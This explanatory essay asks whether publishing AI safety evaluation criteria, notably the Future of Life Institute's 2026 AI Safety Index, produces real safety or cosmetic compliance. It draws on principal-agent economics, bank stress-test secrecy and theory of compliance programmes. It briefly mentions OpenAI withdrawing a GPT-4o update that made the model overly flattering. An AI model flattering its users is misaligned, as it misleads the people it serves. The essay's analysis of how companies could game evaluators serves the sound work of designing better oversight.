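# Does publishing AI safety evaluation criteria produce real safety or cosmetic compliance?

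## What evaluators of AI companies publish, and what cosmetic compliance means

Outside bodies that judge how safely AI companies work usually publish their questions, from which companies can learn both what good practice looks like and what to write down.

The AI companies being evaluated build the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In September 2023 some of them began to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how a company identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as help with building biological weapons. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, records what each framework contains. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had a framework by December 2025. Other groups grade the companies. Stanford's Foundation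 Model Transparency Index, for example, scores how much they disclose. Lawmakers in several American states and the European Union have started to require some of the same practices. Each body's evaluation criteria are the questions, indicators and scoring rules it uses to judge a company. An indicator is a single scored item, such as whether outside experts test a model before release.

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argued in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* that many AI companies want to look responsible, so a poor grade may push them to improve, especially if the grade is public and people regard the grading as legitimate. They hoped for a "race to the top", which could be undermined by "safety washing", where a company claims its framework is better than it is.

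Before any evidence can bear on this, two words need pinning down. One is "publish" and the other is "safer".

### What an evaluator can reveal or withhold

An evaluator can disclose or withhold at least five pieces of information: the topics, the exact questions, the weights and grade boundaries, the sample of evidence it will check, and the date of the check.

Every restaurant owner knows that health inspectors care about a general topic, keeping food cold. An owner may also have read the inspection form, which asks whether the fridge is below a certain temperature, and may know how many points a warm fridge loses and what score fails. But the owner probably doesn't know which of the three fridges the inspector will open, or on which morning. Knowing both would let the owner get by with keeping one fridge cold for a few hours, whereas an owner who knows only the topic has to keep food cold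 in general.

An evaluation of an AI company has the same five pieces. The topic might be outside testing, and the exact question might be how many weeks the testers had. The weights determine how much those weeks count relative to, say, the testers' freedom to publish, and the grade boundaries determine how much of both a company needs for a B. The sample is what the evaluator will look at, which could be one model or all of them, the company's summary or the test logs, a policy or the employees who are supposed to follow it. The date may be a known deadline or the day of a surprise visit.

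"Publishing the criteria" can mean very different things. Alaga and colleagues set out seven criteria, 21 indicators and a description of each of six grades from A to F. They gave no weights, though they acknowledged that the criteria were unlikely to matter equally. They left the choice of sample and date to whoever uses the rubric, and suggested three ways of grading: outside researchers could fill in a survey; they could meet, discuss their grades and revise them (a Delphi study); or an auditor could grade with access to confidential information and key staff. A company could therefore read the whole rubric without learning whether its grader would rely on public documents or also see confidential information.

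METR reveals more in one respect. Its table lists nine elements that safety frameworks commonly contain and names the companies whose frameworks contain each one. Eight of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting the development of a model, and seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. METR describes the frameworks without grading them. But everyone knows that it examines only the text of the policies, so a company missing from a row can see what to add to its policy.

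People who argue about whether evaluators should publish their criteria can therefore easily misunderstand each other. If one means the topics and the other means the date of the visit, they might not disagree at all.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It wants to create "reputational pressure", and in its summary of the July edition, it says it wants to help people tell "genuine safety measures from empty commitments".

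That edition covered nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. It used 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators)
- Current Harms (9)
- Safety Frameworks (4), which follows criteria developed by the non-profit SaferAI
- Existential Safety (4)
- Governance and Accountability (4)
- Information Sharing (10)

The institute's staff collected the evidence, mostly from public sources: company policies, research papers, news reports, benchmark results, and the system cards that companies release to describe a new model and its tests. On 20 April 2026 they also emailed a survey to each of the nine companies, four of which never returned it (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The survey had 35 questions according to the method chapter and 34 according to its own introduction.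 The staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and sent it that day to seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Each expert gave letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is worth 4, a C is worth 2), averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. No company scored higher than a C+.

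A company could have known much of this beforehand. Thirty-five of the 37 indicators came from the previous edition, which Fortune (2025) covered in December, and the institute had already graded eight of the nine companies in that edition. It deliberately keeps the indicators stable so that readers can follow a company over time, but this also makes them predictable. An evaluator who changed the questions every round would surprise the companies but could not tell whether any of them had improved.

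The companies received the exact survey questions more than six weeks before evidence collection closed, and the questions had changed little from earlier editions. Most are multiple choice, and many list their options in order of strictness, so a reader can usually tell which answer the institute prefers. The full survey and answers are now published.

The grading scales are also published. In Risk Assessment, for instance, an A requires state-of-the-art tests with strong "independent review", and a D is for "fragmented assessments". Anyone preparing for the next edition can calculate how much each indicator counts. The six domains have equal weight but different numbers of indicators, so an average indicator in Safety Frameworks counts for one twenty-fourth of the overall score, and one in Information Sharing for only one sixtieth. Half of the Information Sharing indicators depend largely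 on whether a company has signed, submitted or endorsed something, and one of them records whether it returned this survey.

That arithmetic has limits, though, because the institute sets no fixed weights within a domain. One expert may care most about outside testing and another about the range of dangers a company tests for, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The companies know who the experts are, since the panel barely changed from the previous edition, and could read their writing, but they can't know how all seven will weigh a particular set of facts.

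The institute doesn't visit companies or inspect their records. Most of its evidence is material a company chose to publish and answers it chose to give, so the company largely selects the evidence used to judge it. Investigative reporting on practices companies would rather not discuss, safety benchmarks run by outside groups, lawsuits, and accidents provide evidence that a company can anticipate but not edit.

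Companies know roughly when to expect an evaluation because it happens twice a year and they are sent a survey. Surprise visits matter when inspectors check physical conditions, such as the contents of a restaurant's fridge, but the evidence here is mostly published documents, so a surprise date would not change very much.

### One question and two ways to satisfy it

The institute asks companies for "the longest period of time that an external evaluator was given continuous access" to their newest model before release. The options run from less than one week to more than five weeks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both chose the middle option, more than two weeks.

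Suppose a company wants to tick the top box next time. It could give a qualified outside team six weeks with a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests, let the team run as many queries as it needs, and delay the release until its engineers have fixed what the team finds. This would be substantive compliance, which means a change in what the company does that reduces the risk the criterion was written to address. The risk here is that a model reaches the public with a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard that nobody outside the company had the chance to find.

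Suppose instead that the company gives one outside team a six-week login to an early version of the model, with a tight limit on queries and the launch date already fixed. The company can still truthfully tick the same box. This is cosmetic compliance, which means adopting the visible signs of a safety practice without reducing the conduct or risk it is meant to reduce. The definition concerns results, not motives, so a company that sincerely believed in its six-week login would still be complying cosmetically if the access were too limited for the testers to find anything. The Future of Life Institute's panel raised a similar concern when it warned that new AI laws would matter only if governments enforced them rigorously and did not let them become "box-ticking exercises".

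Gaming is slightly different. It means raising a score in ways that do not improve, or even worsen, what the score is meant to measure. This question can be gamed because it asks for the *longest* access that any one tester had. A company that used to give four teams three weeks each could instead give one team six weeks and the other three teams one week each. Its answer would move up to the top box, while the total fell from twelve team-weeks to nine. Gaming and cosmetic compliance often overlap, as they do with the six-week login if the expert graders reward it. But a company can also comply cosmetically to impress journalists or customers when no score is involved. And it can game a benchmark by training a model on the test questions, which involves no safety practice, real or pretended.

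The institute's longer questionnaire closes some of these gaps by also asking how deep the testers' access went, what limits applied to their queries, whether they could publish their findings, and whether they finished before the model went into broad use inside the company. (OpenAI answered that they finished afterwards.) Faking good answers to all of these questions is harder than faking one, but still possible. On depth, the institute asks for the highest level of access that *any* tester received. A company could therefore give one team a long time with a restricted model and another team a few days with an unrestricted one, then claim the better answer on both questions, even though no team had both.

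In the 2026 edition, the institute asked companies for the first time to specify each tester's financial, governance and commercial ties to them. OpenAI replied that METR and the American and British government testing institutes had no financial ties to it. It listed those three, plus the private testing groups Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio, as having no governance ties. Readers can now see a distinction that the word "independent" would have hidden, but the answers don't show whether the new question made any tester more independent.

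### Telling better documents from better conduct

People who say that published criteria "work" may mean that companies' documents improved or that their conduct did. Either can improve without the other, so there are four possible results, which the table shows for the question about testers' access.

| Documents | Conduct | What happens | What evidence would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | The company reports longer access, and testers find problems that it fixes before release | Testers' own accounts, access logs, fixes dated before the launch |
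| Better | No better | The company reports longer access, but testers get no more done or the company ignores them | Unchanged working hours, unanswered findings, safeguards that fail as often as before under outside attack |
| No better | Better | The company gives testers more time and leaves the question blank | Testers' accounts, or better results in outside tests with no change in published policy |
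| No better | No better | The question has no effect | The same answer, or none, in edition after edition, with flat results in outside tests |

The documents column is easy to fill in because anyone can compare two editions of a policy. The conduct column needs evidence that the company did not write for the evaluator. Two answers to another survey question show the difference. The institute asked which parts of an emergency response capability each company had in place. Z.ai ticked all five boxes, including a live drill within the past year and a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within twelve hours. OpenAI ticked none and instead wrote a description, citing its 2025 withdrawal of an update that had made its GPT-4o model overly flattering. Outsiders could see that withdrawal happen. Z.ai may well have run its drill, but outsiders can't confirm that from a ticked box.

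The best evidence usually comes from outcome measures, which track results, such as violations or safeguards that fail under test, rather than policies and procedures. The Index contains some of these, including four sets of safety benchmarks and a record of serious incidents. It also assesses a company's whistleblowing policy separately from how the company has treated people who spoke up. The reviewers found Meta's policy reasonable but marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement against someone. Using separate indicators makes this gap between policy and conduct visible, but only a comparison over time, rather than a single snapshot, could show whether publishing the question had improved either one.

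At least one of the Index's indicators is a candidate for the bottom row of the table. It covers whether a company hires independent experts to check its own safety evaluations. The indicator was already in the December edition, and in July the entry for all nine companies was "Not Mentioned". Half a year is not long to find and hire an auditor, so this is weak evidence. Still, it shows that an indicator can be public for months without prompting companies to publish even a paragraph in response, at least when meeting it would be expensive.

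Even in the top row, the published question may not be what caused the change. A company might give testers more time because a new law requires it, or because its models have become more dangerous and its own staff are worried. Evaluators can look for the question's effect by comparing the company with similar companies that nobody grades, or the practice with similar practices that nobody asks about. The second comparison is often more practical. For example, the survey covers weeks of access but not the hours testers actually worked. If the weeks rise from one edition to the next and the hours stay flat, the company probably extended access because of the questionnaire. If both rise, the questionnaire is probably not the only cause.

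The institute has no access to that kind of information. It writes that it "cannot independently verify individual company claims and must assume official reports are truthful", and it calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. It also says it often can't distinguish a company that does little from a company that says little, so the third and fourth rows of the table can look the same. It leaves some subjects out. For example, it does not grade how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) passes on a similar warning that the scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs in production.

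The Index gives two slightly different accounts of how far Google DeepMind has put its safety framework into practice. In the survey, the company chose the highest option, fully implemented. The grading sheet that went to the experts describes the same framework as "published and implementation in progress". One of the two must be out of date or mistaken, and the graders could not check the company's records to find out which.

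## Economic theory on announcing or hiding a test

Economists have studied the evaluator's difficulty for decades as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal wants work done but sees only part of what the agent doing it does. Here the evaluator is the principal and the AI company is the agent. None of the economists below wrote about AI companies, and their models leave out a great deal. But the models help identify which facts matter, and secrecy turns out to matter less than how much a bad result hurts the company and how closely the evaluator looks.

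### Work that an evaluator can't measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when the employer could measure part of the work and pay for that part. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

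In their model, an agent divides its hours between two activities, and the principal can measure only one. If the agent spends no time on the other, the whole job is worth nothing. The agent cares only about its total hours, and will willingly work up to a certain number without a bonus.

If the principal pays a bonus for the measured activity, the agent stops doing the vital activity, which is just as tiring per hour but earns no bonus. The job then becomes worthless to the principal. With a flat wage, the agent works the hours it is happy to work, and it splits them as the principal asks because it has no reason to favour either activity. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though the principal has a usable measure.

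As a hypothetical example, suppose a company's safety team willingly works 100 hours a week, half on documentation and half on searching for dangers nobody has thought of. Suppose also that the value of its work is the two multiplied together, or 50 × 50 = 2,500. A rating that rewards only documentation might raise the total to 120 hours but shift all of them to documentation, which would reduce the value to 120 × 0 = 0.

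Most cases are less extreme, and Holmstrom and Milgrom also derived a formula for them. Leaving out an adjustment for risk, the ideal reward for an extra hour of measured work is M − U × s, where M is the value of that hour to the principal, U is the value of an hour of unmeasured work, and s is the number of hours of unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra hour of measured work. The reward should shrink if the two activities compete for the same people, because s is then positive, and grow if measured work makes unmeasured work easier, because s is then negative. For example, keeping careful logs of test results probably helps a team search for unexpected dangers, but taking the team off that search in launch week to write a forty-page policy probably doesn't.

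Some evidence supports the theory, though it concerns salespeople. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, which sell through their own employees in some districts and through independent representatives in others. The best predictor of whether a firm used employees was how hard it was to measure each person's sales.

Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this problem, because the company still knows that nobody can measure how many hours its staff spend following their curiosity. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving one worker the measurable tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest. An AI company could divide the work between two teams in this way, but an outside evaluator can't make it do so, or stop it from moving staff from the second team to the first.

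### Four checks and ten practices

An evaluator could check some practices individually but not all at once. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compared high-stakes testing to catching speeding drivers. Police who announce their locations can slow traffic only there. If they keep the locations secret, they may slow traffic everywhere, or nowhere if drivers decide that the fine is too small or the chance of meeting a patrol too low.

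Suppose N practices would each reduce risk, and the evaluator can check k of them. Each practice costs the company c, and each failed check costs it F. If the evaluator announces which k it will check, the company does those k when F > c and skips the rest. If the evaluator keeps them secret, each practice has a k/N chance of being checked, so skipping one costs the company (k/N)F on average. The company then does all N practices if (k/N)F > c, and none otherwise.

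Suppose a company can adopt ten safety practices at a cost of 1 each, and an evaluator will check four of them. If the penalty for each failed check is 5, announcing the four checks leads the company to adopt only those four practices. Keeping them secret leads it to adopt all ten, because skipping a practice carries an expected penalty of 0.4 × 5 = 2, which is more than the cost of adopting it. If the penalty is 2, announcing still yields four practices, but secrecy yields none, because the expected penalty falls to 0.8. Secrecy yields more practices when the penalty is above 2.5, and announcing yields more when it is between 1 and 2.5. Below 1, the company adopts none either way.

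Only the ratio of the penalty F to the burden c matters, so a more burdensome practice has the same effect as a weaker penalty. Lazear therefore recommends telling students who find learning hard exactly what will be on the test, because they will learn those items but would give up if they had to learn the whole syllabus.

Counting practices also treats them as equally valuable, which favours secrecy. If the evaluator announces the four that matter most, and those four prevent 80% of the harm that all ten would, getting all ten prevents only a quarter more harm than getting the four.

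An evaluator with weak penalties can also concentrate its checks in certain years. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, found that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional bursts of heavy surveillance. In the illustration, the evaluator could keep the penalty at 2 but replace four secret checks every year with six in each of two years and none in the third, telling companies at the start of each year which kind it is. In a six-check year, the expected penalty for skipping a practice is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the company does all ten. That averages 6.7 practices a year, compared with four for an announced list and none for four secret checks every year. This approach helps only if the practices do some good even when a company drops them every third year.

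### When the company can fake a practice

So far the company could only do a practice or skip it. Suppose it can also fake one at a cost of 0.3, and that an evaluator who checks a fake detects it with probability q. If the fake is detected, the company receives the full penalty.

Suppose the penalty is 5 and q is the chance that the evaluator detects a fake it checks. With announced items, a fake costs the company 0.3 + 5q on average and the real practice costs 1, so real effort is cheaper once q is above 0.14. With secret items, the evaluator checks each practice only 40% of the time, so a fake costs 0.3 + 2q on average and real effort is cheaper only once q is above 0.35. Secrecy makes faking more attractive because a fake that goes unchecked carries no penalty.

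| Penalty per failed check | Chance that a check exposes a fake | Company's response to four announced items | Company's response to four secret items out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | Fakes 4 | Fakes 10 |
| 5 | 0.25 | Does 4 | Fakes 10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | Does 4 | Does 10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Fakes 4 | Fakes 10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | Does 4 | Fakes 10 |
| 2 | 0.80 | Does 4 | Does nothing |

Secrecy is the better policy in only one of the six rows, the one with high stakes and fairly deep checks. In the second and fifth rows it does harm, because it produces ten sets of good documents in place of four real practices. Someone who judged the two policies by companies' paperwork would choose the wrong one.

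Under both policies, a company does better with real effort than with faking when the chance of a check, times the chance that the check exposes a fake (q), times the penalty, is greater than what the company saves by faking (0.7 here). An evaluator can raise any of the three. With secret items and a penalty of 5, the company fakes all ten practices if there are four checks that each catch 30% of fakes, but makes all ten real if there are three checks that each catch 60%. Punishing a fake more heavily than an honest gap also encourages real effort. If the penalty for an exposed fake rises from 5 to 10, both thresholds for q are halved, to 0.07 and 0.175.

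The illustration rests on strong assumptions. The company knows all the numbers and cares only about averages. The practices cost the same, and doing one doesn't make another cheaper. Nobody at the company wants to do any of them for their own sake, and the evaluator always notices when a practice is missing altogether. The last two assumptions are probably the least realistic. Plenty of people at AI companies care about safety and would do some of the ten practices even without an evaluator.

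### Partial disclosure in bank stress tests

In a stress test, a regulator uses a set of formulas to estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe crisis. A bank that knew the formulas could take on more of the risks they underestimate. Regulators have made different choices about whether to publish the formulas.

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) analyzes the choice between announcing and hiding a test with a simple theory. A bank can buy a safe asset or a risky one. It always prefers the risky one, but society is better off only if the risky asset would hold up in a crisis. The bank knows whether it would. The regulator has a rough estimate and passes the bank if that estimate is above a pass mark. If the bank passes, it gains u. If it fails, it loses c and must switch to the safe asset. A bank that thinks its chance of passing is p buys the risky asset when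 p × u is at least (1 − p) × c, or equivalently when p is at least c/(u + c).

If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank knows whether it will pass, so it buys the asset whenever the estimate is good enough, even if it knows the asset is rotten. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to guess. A bank considering a rotten asset will expect a poor estimate and often stay away. But a bank considering a good asset may also pass up a useful investment, because a rough formula could fail it by mistake.

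Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good asset has a 60% chance of passing and a bad one 30%. On an easier test the chances are 80% and 50%, and on a harder one 40% and 15%. A cautious bank loses twice as much by failing as it gains by passing, so it buys only if its chance of passing is at least 67%. A reckless bank loses only a quarter as much as it gains, so it buys if its chance is at least 20%. The table shows how often each bank would buy each kind of asset if offered one.

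| Regulator's policy | Cautious bank | Reckless bank |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal the estimate, normal test | Good 60%, bad 30% | Good 60%, bad 30% |
| Secret, normal test | Good 0%, bad 0% | Good 60%, bad 30% |
| Secret, easier test | Good 80%, bad 0% | Good 80%, bad 50% |
| Secret, harder test | Good 0%, bad 0% | Good 40%, bad 0% |
| Announce only very high estimates, normal test | Good 40%, bad 15% | Good 60%, bad 15% |

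If the regulator deals only with the cautious bank, it should keep the estimate secret and make the test easier. In the working paper behind the article, Leitner and Williams (2020) proved more generally that a regulator who can freely choose the pass mark always does better with full secrecy than with full disclosure.

The reckless bank is harder to handle. A harder test stops it from buying bad assets but also makes it lose a third of its good ones. The last row shows a compromise, in which the regulator tells the bank when its estimate is very high and otherwise says nothing. If 40% of good assets and 15% of bad ones get this green light, a bank that hears nothing can infer that a bad asset has only a 15 in 85 chance of passing, or 18%, so even the reckless bank doesn't buy it. A good asset still has a 20 in 60 chance, so the bank buys it. The drawback is that a bad asset sometimes gets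 the green light, and the bank then buys it. Leitner and Williams found that such partial disclosure can beat full secrecy when banks have a strong appetite for risk.

Differences between banks can reverse the result. Suppose one bank is terrified of failing the test and another doesn't mind failing. If the test is secret, the first bank avoids any asset that might fail, while the second invests as it would have anyway. If both banks face the same pass mark, the regulator does better to reveal everything, provided that the assets its formula passes are good on the whole.

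Among AI companies, one with an unusual safety method that works most resembles the cautious bank. If the company doesn't know whether the evaluator will give credit for its method, it may switch to a standard one. But published criteria can also narrow what companies do. Leitner and Williams warn that if a regulator merely shows how its formulas treat some example portfolios, too many banks may buy those portfolios and then get into trouble together. AI companies that all ran the same published tests would miss the same dangers.

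The bank in this theory can't lie about its asset. Zhao (2023), in *Regulatory Model Secrecy and Bank Reporting Discretion*, lets the bank blur its report at a cost, which is closer to an AI company filling in a survey. The effect of disclosing the test on manipulation then depends on the two mistakes the regulator can make, passing a bad asset and failing a good one. If they do about equal damage, disclosure reduces manipulation on average. If one is much worse, disclosure increases manipulation, and the regulator should keep the test secret. With dangerous AI models, praising a careless company is probably much worse than faulting a careful one, so Zhao's result favours secrecy. This applies only if the evaluator, like Zhao's regulator, adjusts its pass mark to allow for unreliable reports.

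### Hiding only the weights

An evaluator can also publish its topics and hide how much each one counts. In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole field if they couldn't tell which part the examiners would pick. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) quotes him and contrasts his proposal with the magazine *U.S. News*, which published the exact weights in its ranking of American law schools. Some schools cut full-time places to raise their median entrance scores, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

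In Ederer and his co-authors' model, the principal wants an agent to balance two tasks. Each agent finds one task easier, and the principal doesn't know which. If the principal publishes the weight each task carries in the score, the agent is tempted to do only the easier one. No set of published formulas that add up weighted scores gets both kinds of agent to do both tasks, even if the agent can choose among the formulas. The principal can solve this by announcing two sets of weights and choosing between them at random, without telling the agent which will apply.

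Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two tasks counts triple and which counts single. An agent with ten hours can put them all into one task and score either 30 or 10, or split them evenly and score a certain 20. The average is 20 either way. A risk-averse agent will split its hours, while one that cares only about averages will put all ten into whichever task is easier. Hidden weights therefore produce balanced effort only from risk-averse agents, who will want higher pay for bearing the risk. Ederer and colleagues proved that published weights are better if the agent isn't risk-averse enough, if the principal already knows which task the agent prefers, or if the principal doesn't much need balance. Hidden weights are better when, for example, the agent only slightly prefers one task.

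The AI Safety Index already hides some of its weights by letting its experts choose them. But unless those experts have the same biases, their average grade will vary less than any one expert's grade, so a company has less reason to hedge.

Hiding a test's weights may also lead people to improve the wrong things. In *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) studied agents who try to pass a test while unsure how it weighs their features. These agents favour features that they expect to count for a lot and whose weight they feel sure of, which may not be the features the evaluator wants them to improve. A patient who wants a lower heart-risk score might take cholesterol pills when the doctor would prefer a better diet. An AI company that doesn't know an evaluator's weights would probably start with whatever every evaluator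 is sure to count, such as a published safety framework.

### Criteria that make faking the expensive option

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked when an evaluator can publish its whole scoring rule and still get honest work. In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 to the homework alone.

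A teacher can make studying a student's best plan even though cheating raises either score faster. A student who studies for six hours earns 12 points on the test and 12 on the homework, while one who splits those hours in any way between cheating on the test and copying the homework earns 18 in total. Studying is the best plan as long as the test and the homework each count for between a third and two thirds of the grade. If the teacher counts only the test, cheating earns 18 points and studying earns 12.

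Whether a grading rule can make studying worthwhile depends on how long a cheat needs to match the gains from an hour of studying. Here, those gains are 2 points on the test and 2 on the homework, and cheating takes 40 minutes for each, or 80 minutes in total. If cheating earned 5 points an hour, it would take only 48 minutes, and no choice of weights could make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the same kind of comparison gives the answer in the general case. They also found that if any sensible rule can induce honest work, so can a simple weighted sum of the scores, which an evaluator can set out in a points table that anyone can read.

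So the practical advice is to choose indicators that a single real practice would improve together, but that a company would have to fake one by one. For example, six weeks of proper outside testing would improve a company's answers on how long testers had and how deep their access was, and should also improve the testers' own account and how well the model withstands attacks by other people. If the Index asked how deep the longest-serving tester's access was, a company would need to give one team both time and deep access to score well.

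Kleinberg and Raghavan assume the student always spends all six hours on something, so their result covers how effort is divided but not how much of it there is. A company can also do less of everything, and balanced weights won't prevent that if nobody minds a bad grade. The evaluator also needs some idea of how easy each indicator is to fake, which may change as companies get practice.

### What publication does besides setting incentives

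Kleinberg and Raghavan give two reasons not to rely on secrecy. People can work out a hidden rule by watching the decisions it produces, and until they do, insiders have an advantage over outsiders. An AI company whose staff know the graders socially would learn more about a secret test than a newcomer in another country would.

The models above leave out two further benefits of publishing. The first is that outsiders can contest a bad criterion. The economists mostly assume that the principal knows what it wants and how the measures relate to it. In AI safety, evaluators are still working out which practices reduce risk, and they write some questions badly. Anyone who reads the Index's published survey can spot the loophole in its question about the longest access. If the survey were secret, only the companies answering it would see the loophole, and they would have little reason to mention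 it.

The second benefit is that outsiders can hold the evaluator to its own rules. An evaluator with secret criteria could raise the bar for a company it dislikes, or lower it for a funder, and nobody could tell. Even an honest evaluator is tempted to bend its rules. Under the best policies Leitner and Williams found, the regulator sometimes fails a bank it now believes made a good investment, because the threat of failure kept the bank careful. When the time comes, the regulator would rather pass the bank. It would also rather withhold a green light it had promised. In Zhao's model, a regulator that can't commit to a disclosure policy always ends up disclosing, and is worse off as a result.

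These benefits don't require an evaluator to publish everything before the test. It could publish its questions and scoring rules in advance and withhold only which sample of evidence it will check, roughly as a tax authority does with audits. Or it could release the full grading notes afterwards, which would be too late to help a company that disputes this year's grade but would leave time to fix the question for next year.

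### The fit with AI companies

Some of the assumptions fit AI companies well. These companies know far more about their models than any evaluator does. Many safety practices are also worth little without each other, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed. For example, finding a dangerous flaw achieves nothing if nobody fixes it.

The penalty fits much less well. Leitner and Williams's summary for general readers, *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), suggests that failing may hurt a bank through the market's reaction, changes to its capital plan, and damage to its managers' reputations. The regulator can also make the bank reduce its risk. A non-profit that grades AI companies can't stop anyone from releasing a model. Often its only penalty is damage to a company's reputation, which depends on the whole report card, so failing one indicator may do very little harm. Four companies didn't return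 the Index's survey, even though returning it was an indicator. Perhaps some of them thought that honest answers would look worse than silence, or that a better grade wasn't worth a few days of an employee's time.

A low penalty for failing rules out the result that makes secrecy attractive. That leaves an announced list, which works for practices that are less of a burden than the embarrassment of failing. Publishing a whistleblowing policy may be one of them. Delaying a major release by six weeks almost certainly isn't, and the models predict that companies will skip such a practice or fake it. The penalty also varies, since a company that sells to hospitals and governments has more to lose from a D than one whose customers choose by price. An evaluator has to grade them all on the same scale, and Leitner and Williams found that revealing the test can be better than hiding it in that situation.

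The chance of exposing a fake also matters, and it is close to zero for many indicators because the Future of Life Institute can't check company records. The institute can't ask a survey question without revealing it. It could hide which answers it will verify, but that would achieve nothing until somebody had the access to verify them. In the illustration with a penalty of 5, raising the chance of exposing a fake from 10% to 20% turns four fakes on announced items into real practices. Hiding the items at that point would result in ten fakes.

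## How companies fill in vague criteria: the theory of negotiated governance

The economic models above assume that the evaluator decides what counts as carrying out a practice, but often the company decides, at least at first. A law may demand "reasonable care" or an "effective" programme without describing either, so someone has to work out what the company should do.

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the American law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that companies and their advisers do most of the work of deciding what vague rules require, and that they choose measures that reduce a company's legal risk whether or not they reduce misconduct. She used the term "negotiated governance" for regulation in which the regulated companies help write, interpret and apply the rules. She was writing about corporate crime and discrimination, but AI safety criteria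 have many of the same gaps.

### What an "effective" programme is worth

A compliance programme is a company's internal codes, training, reporting channels and monitoring meant to prevent breaches of the law. In 1991 the US Sentencing Commission issued guidelines for fining companies convicted of federal crimes. The judge multiplies a base fine by a number between 0.05 and 4, depending on how much the company was to blame. An effective compliance programme can cut the fine by up to 60%.

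The guidelines list the minimum steps, including a written code, training, monitoring, a way for staff to report violations without reprisal, and a senior person in charge. Industry helped shape that list. In the 1980s, after a whistleblower exposed fraud and kickbacks among defence contractors, 55 of them agreed to adopt ethics codes and appoint ethics officers, largely to keep regulators away. Their representatives later testified to the commission, and the guidelines closely resemble their scheme. The commission had also considered basing fines on the harm a crime caused and the chance of catching it, but dropped the idea partly because nobody could measure either reliably.

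Between 1994 and 2001, judges gave the sentence reduction for an effective programme to only two organisations, which seems to count against Krawiec's argument. She argues that most companies sentenced under the guidelines were small, and either had no programme or had senior managers who took part in the crime. Large companies, she says, usually negotiate a settlement instead, and their programmes help them do so. That is plausible, but if she is right, most of the benefit comes in private negotiations, where it is hard to measure.

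### Law as an incomplete contract

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't settle what happens in every situation. The parties can't foresee everything, and writing it all down would cost too much. One party may also see things it can't prove in court, such as how hard the other party worked. Krawiec argues that laws have gaps for the same reasons, and that legislators sometimes leave gaps on purpose so that somebody else has to make the unpopular decisions. The people who fill these gaps can do so to their own advantage.

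She divides the process into four phases, while warning that they overlap in practice. In the first, a legislature or agency passes a rule.

In the second, lawyers, consultants and personnel managers tell companies what the rule requires. Executives rarely read laws themselves, so they depend on these advisers, who benefit when the risk sounds large and they sell the remedy. The advisers may sincerely believe what they say. Krawiec cites research on personnel journals, which warned of an "explosion" of lawsuits over wrongful dismissal when the think tank RAND estimated that jury trials cost $2.56 per worker a year. Companies also have their own preferences, and one told not to discriminate would rather adopt a policy and hold a training day than give up control over whom it hires.

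In the third phase, one interpretation of the law spreads through conferences, newsletters and professional associations until it becomes the industry standard. In the fourth, a judge or regulator must decide whether that standard satisfies the law. Judges have little time and often no special expertise, and they see only the cases people bring. Many compare the defendant with the rest of its industry and approve what most companies already do. After that, a company without the standard programme looks negligent, even if it doesn't need one.

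According to this argument, a judge can see whether a company has a code of conduct, a training schedule and a telephone hotline, but any company can copy these. It is much harder to establish whether employees trust the hotline, especially after something has gone wrong. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore set up the visible parts, reduce its liability and keep breaking the law.

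Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, argued that some companies buy just enough compliance to shift the blame onto "wayward" employees, and then have less reason to be careful. If so, a compliance programme could make conduct worse.

This shows only that misconduct could stay the same. To make her case, Krawiec also needs evidence that programmes fail to deter misconduct. She found little research either way, though the larger studies showed no sign that the programmes work. She also thinks most managers want to prevent violations.

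### How a complaints procedure became a legal defence

Krawiec's main example is American harassment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work, but doesn't define it or explain how employers can show they have complied. Many employers responded by setting up grievance procedures, which let employees complain inside the company.

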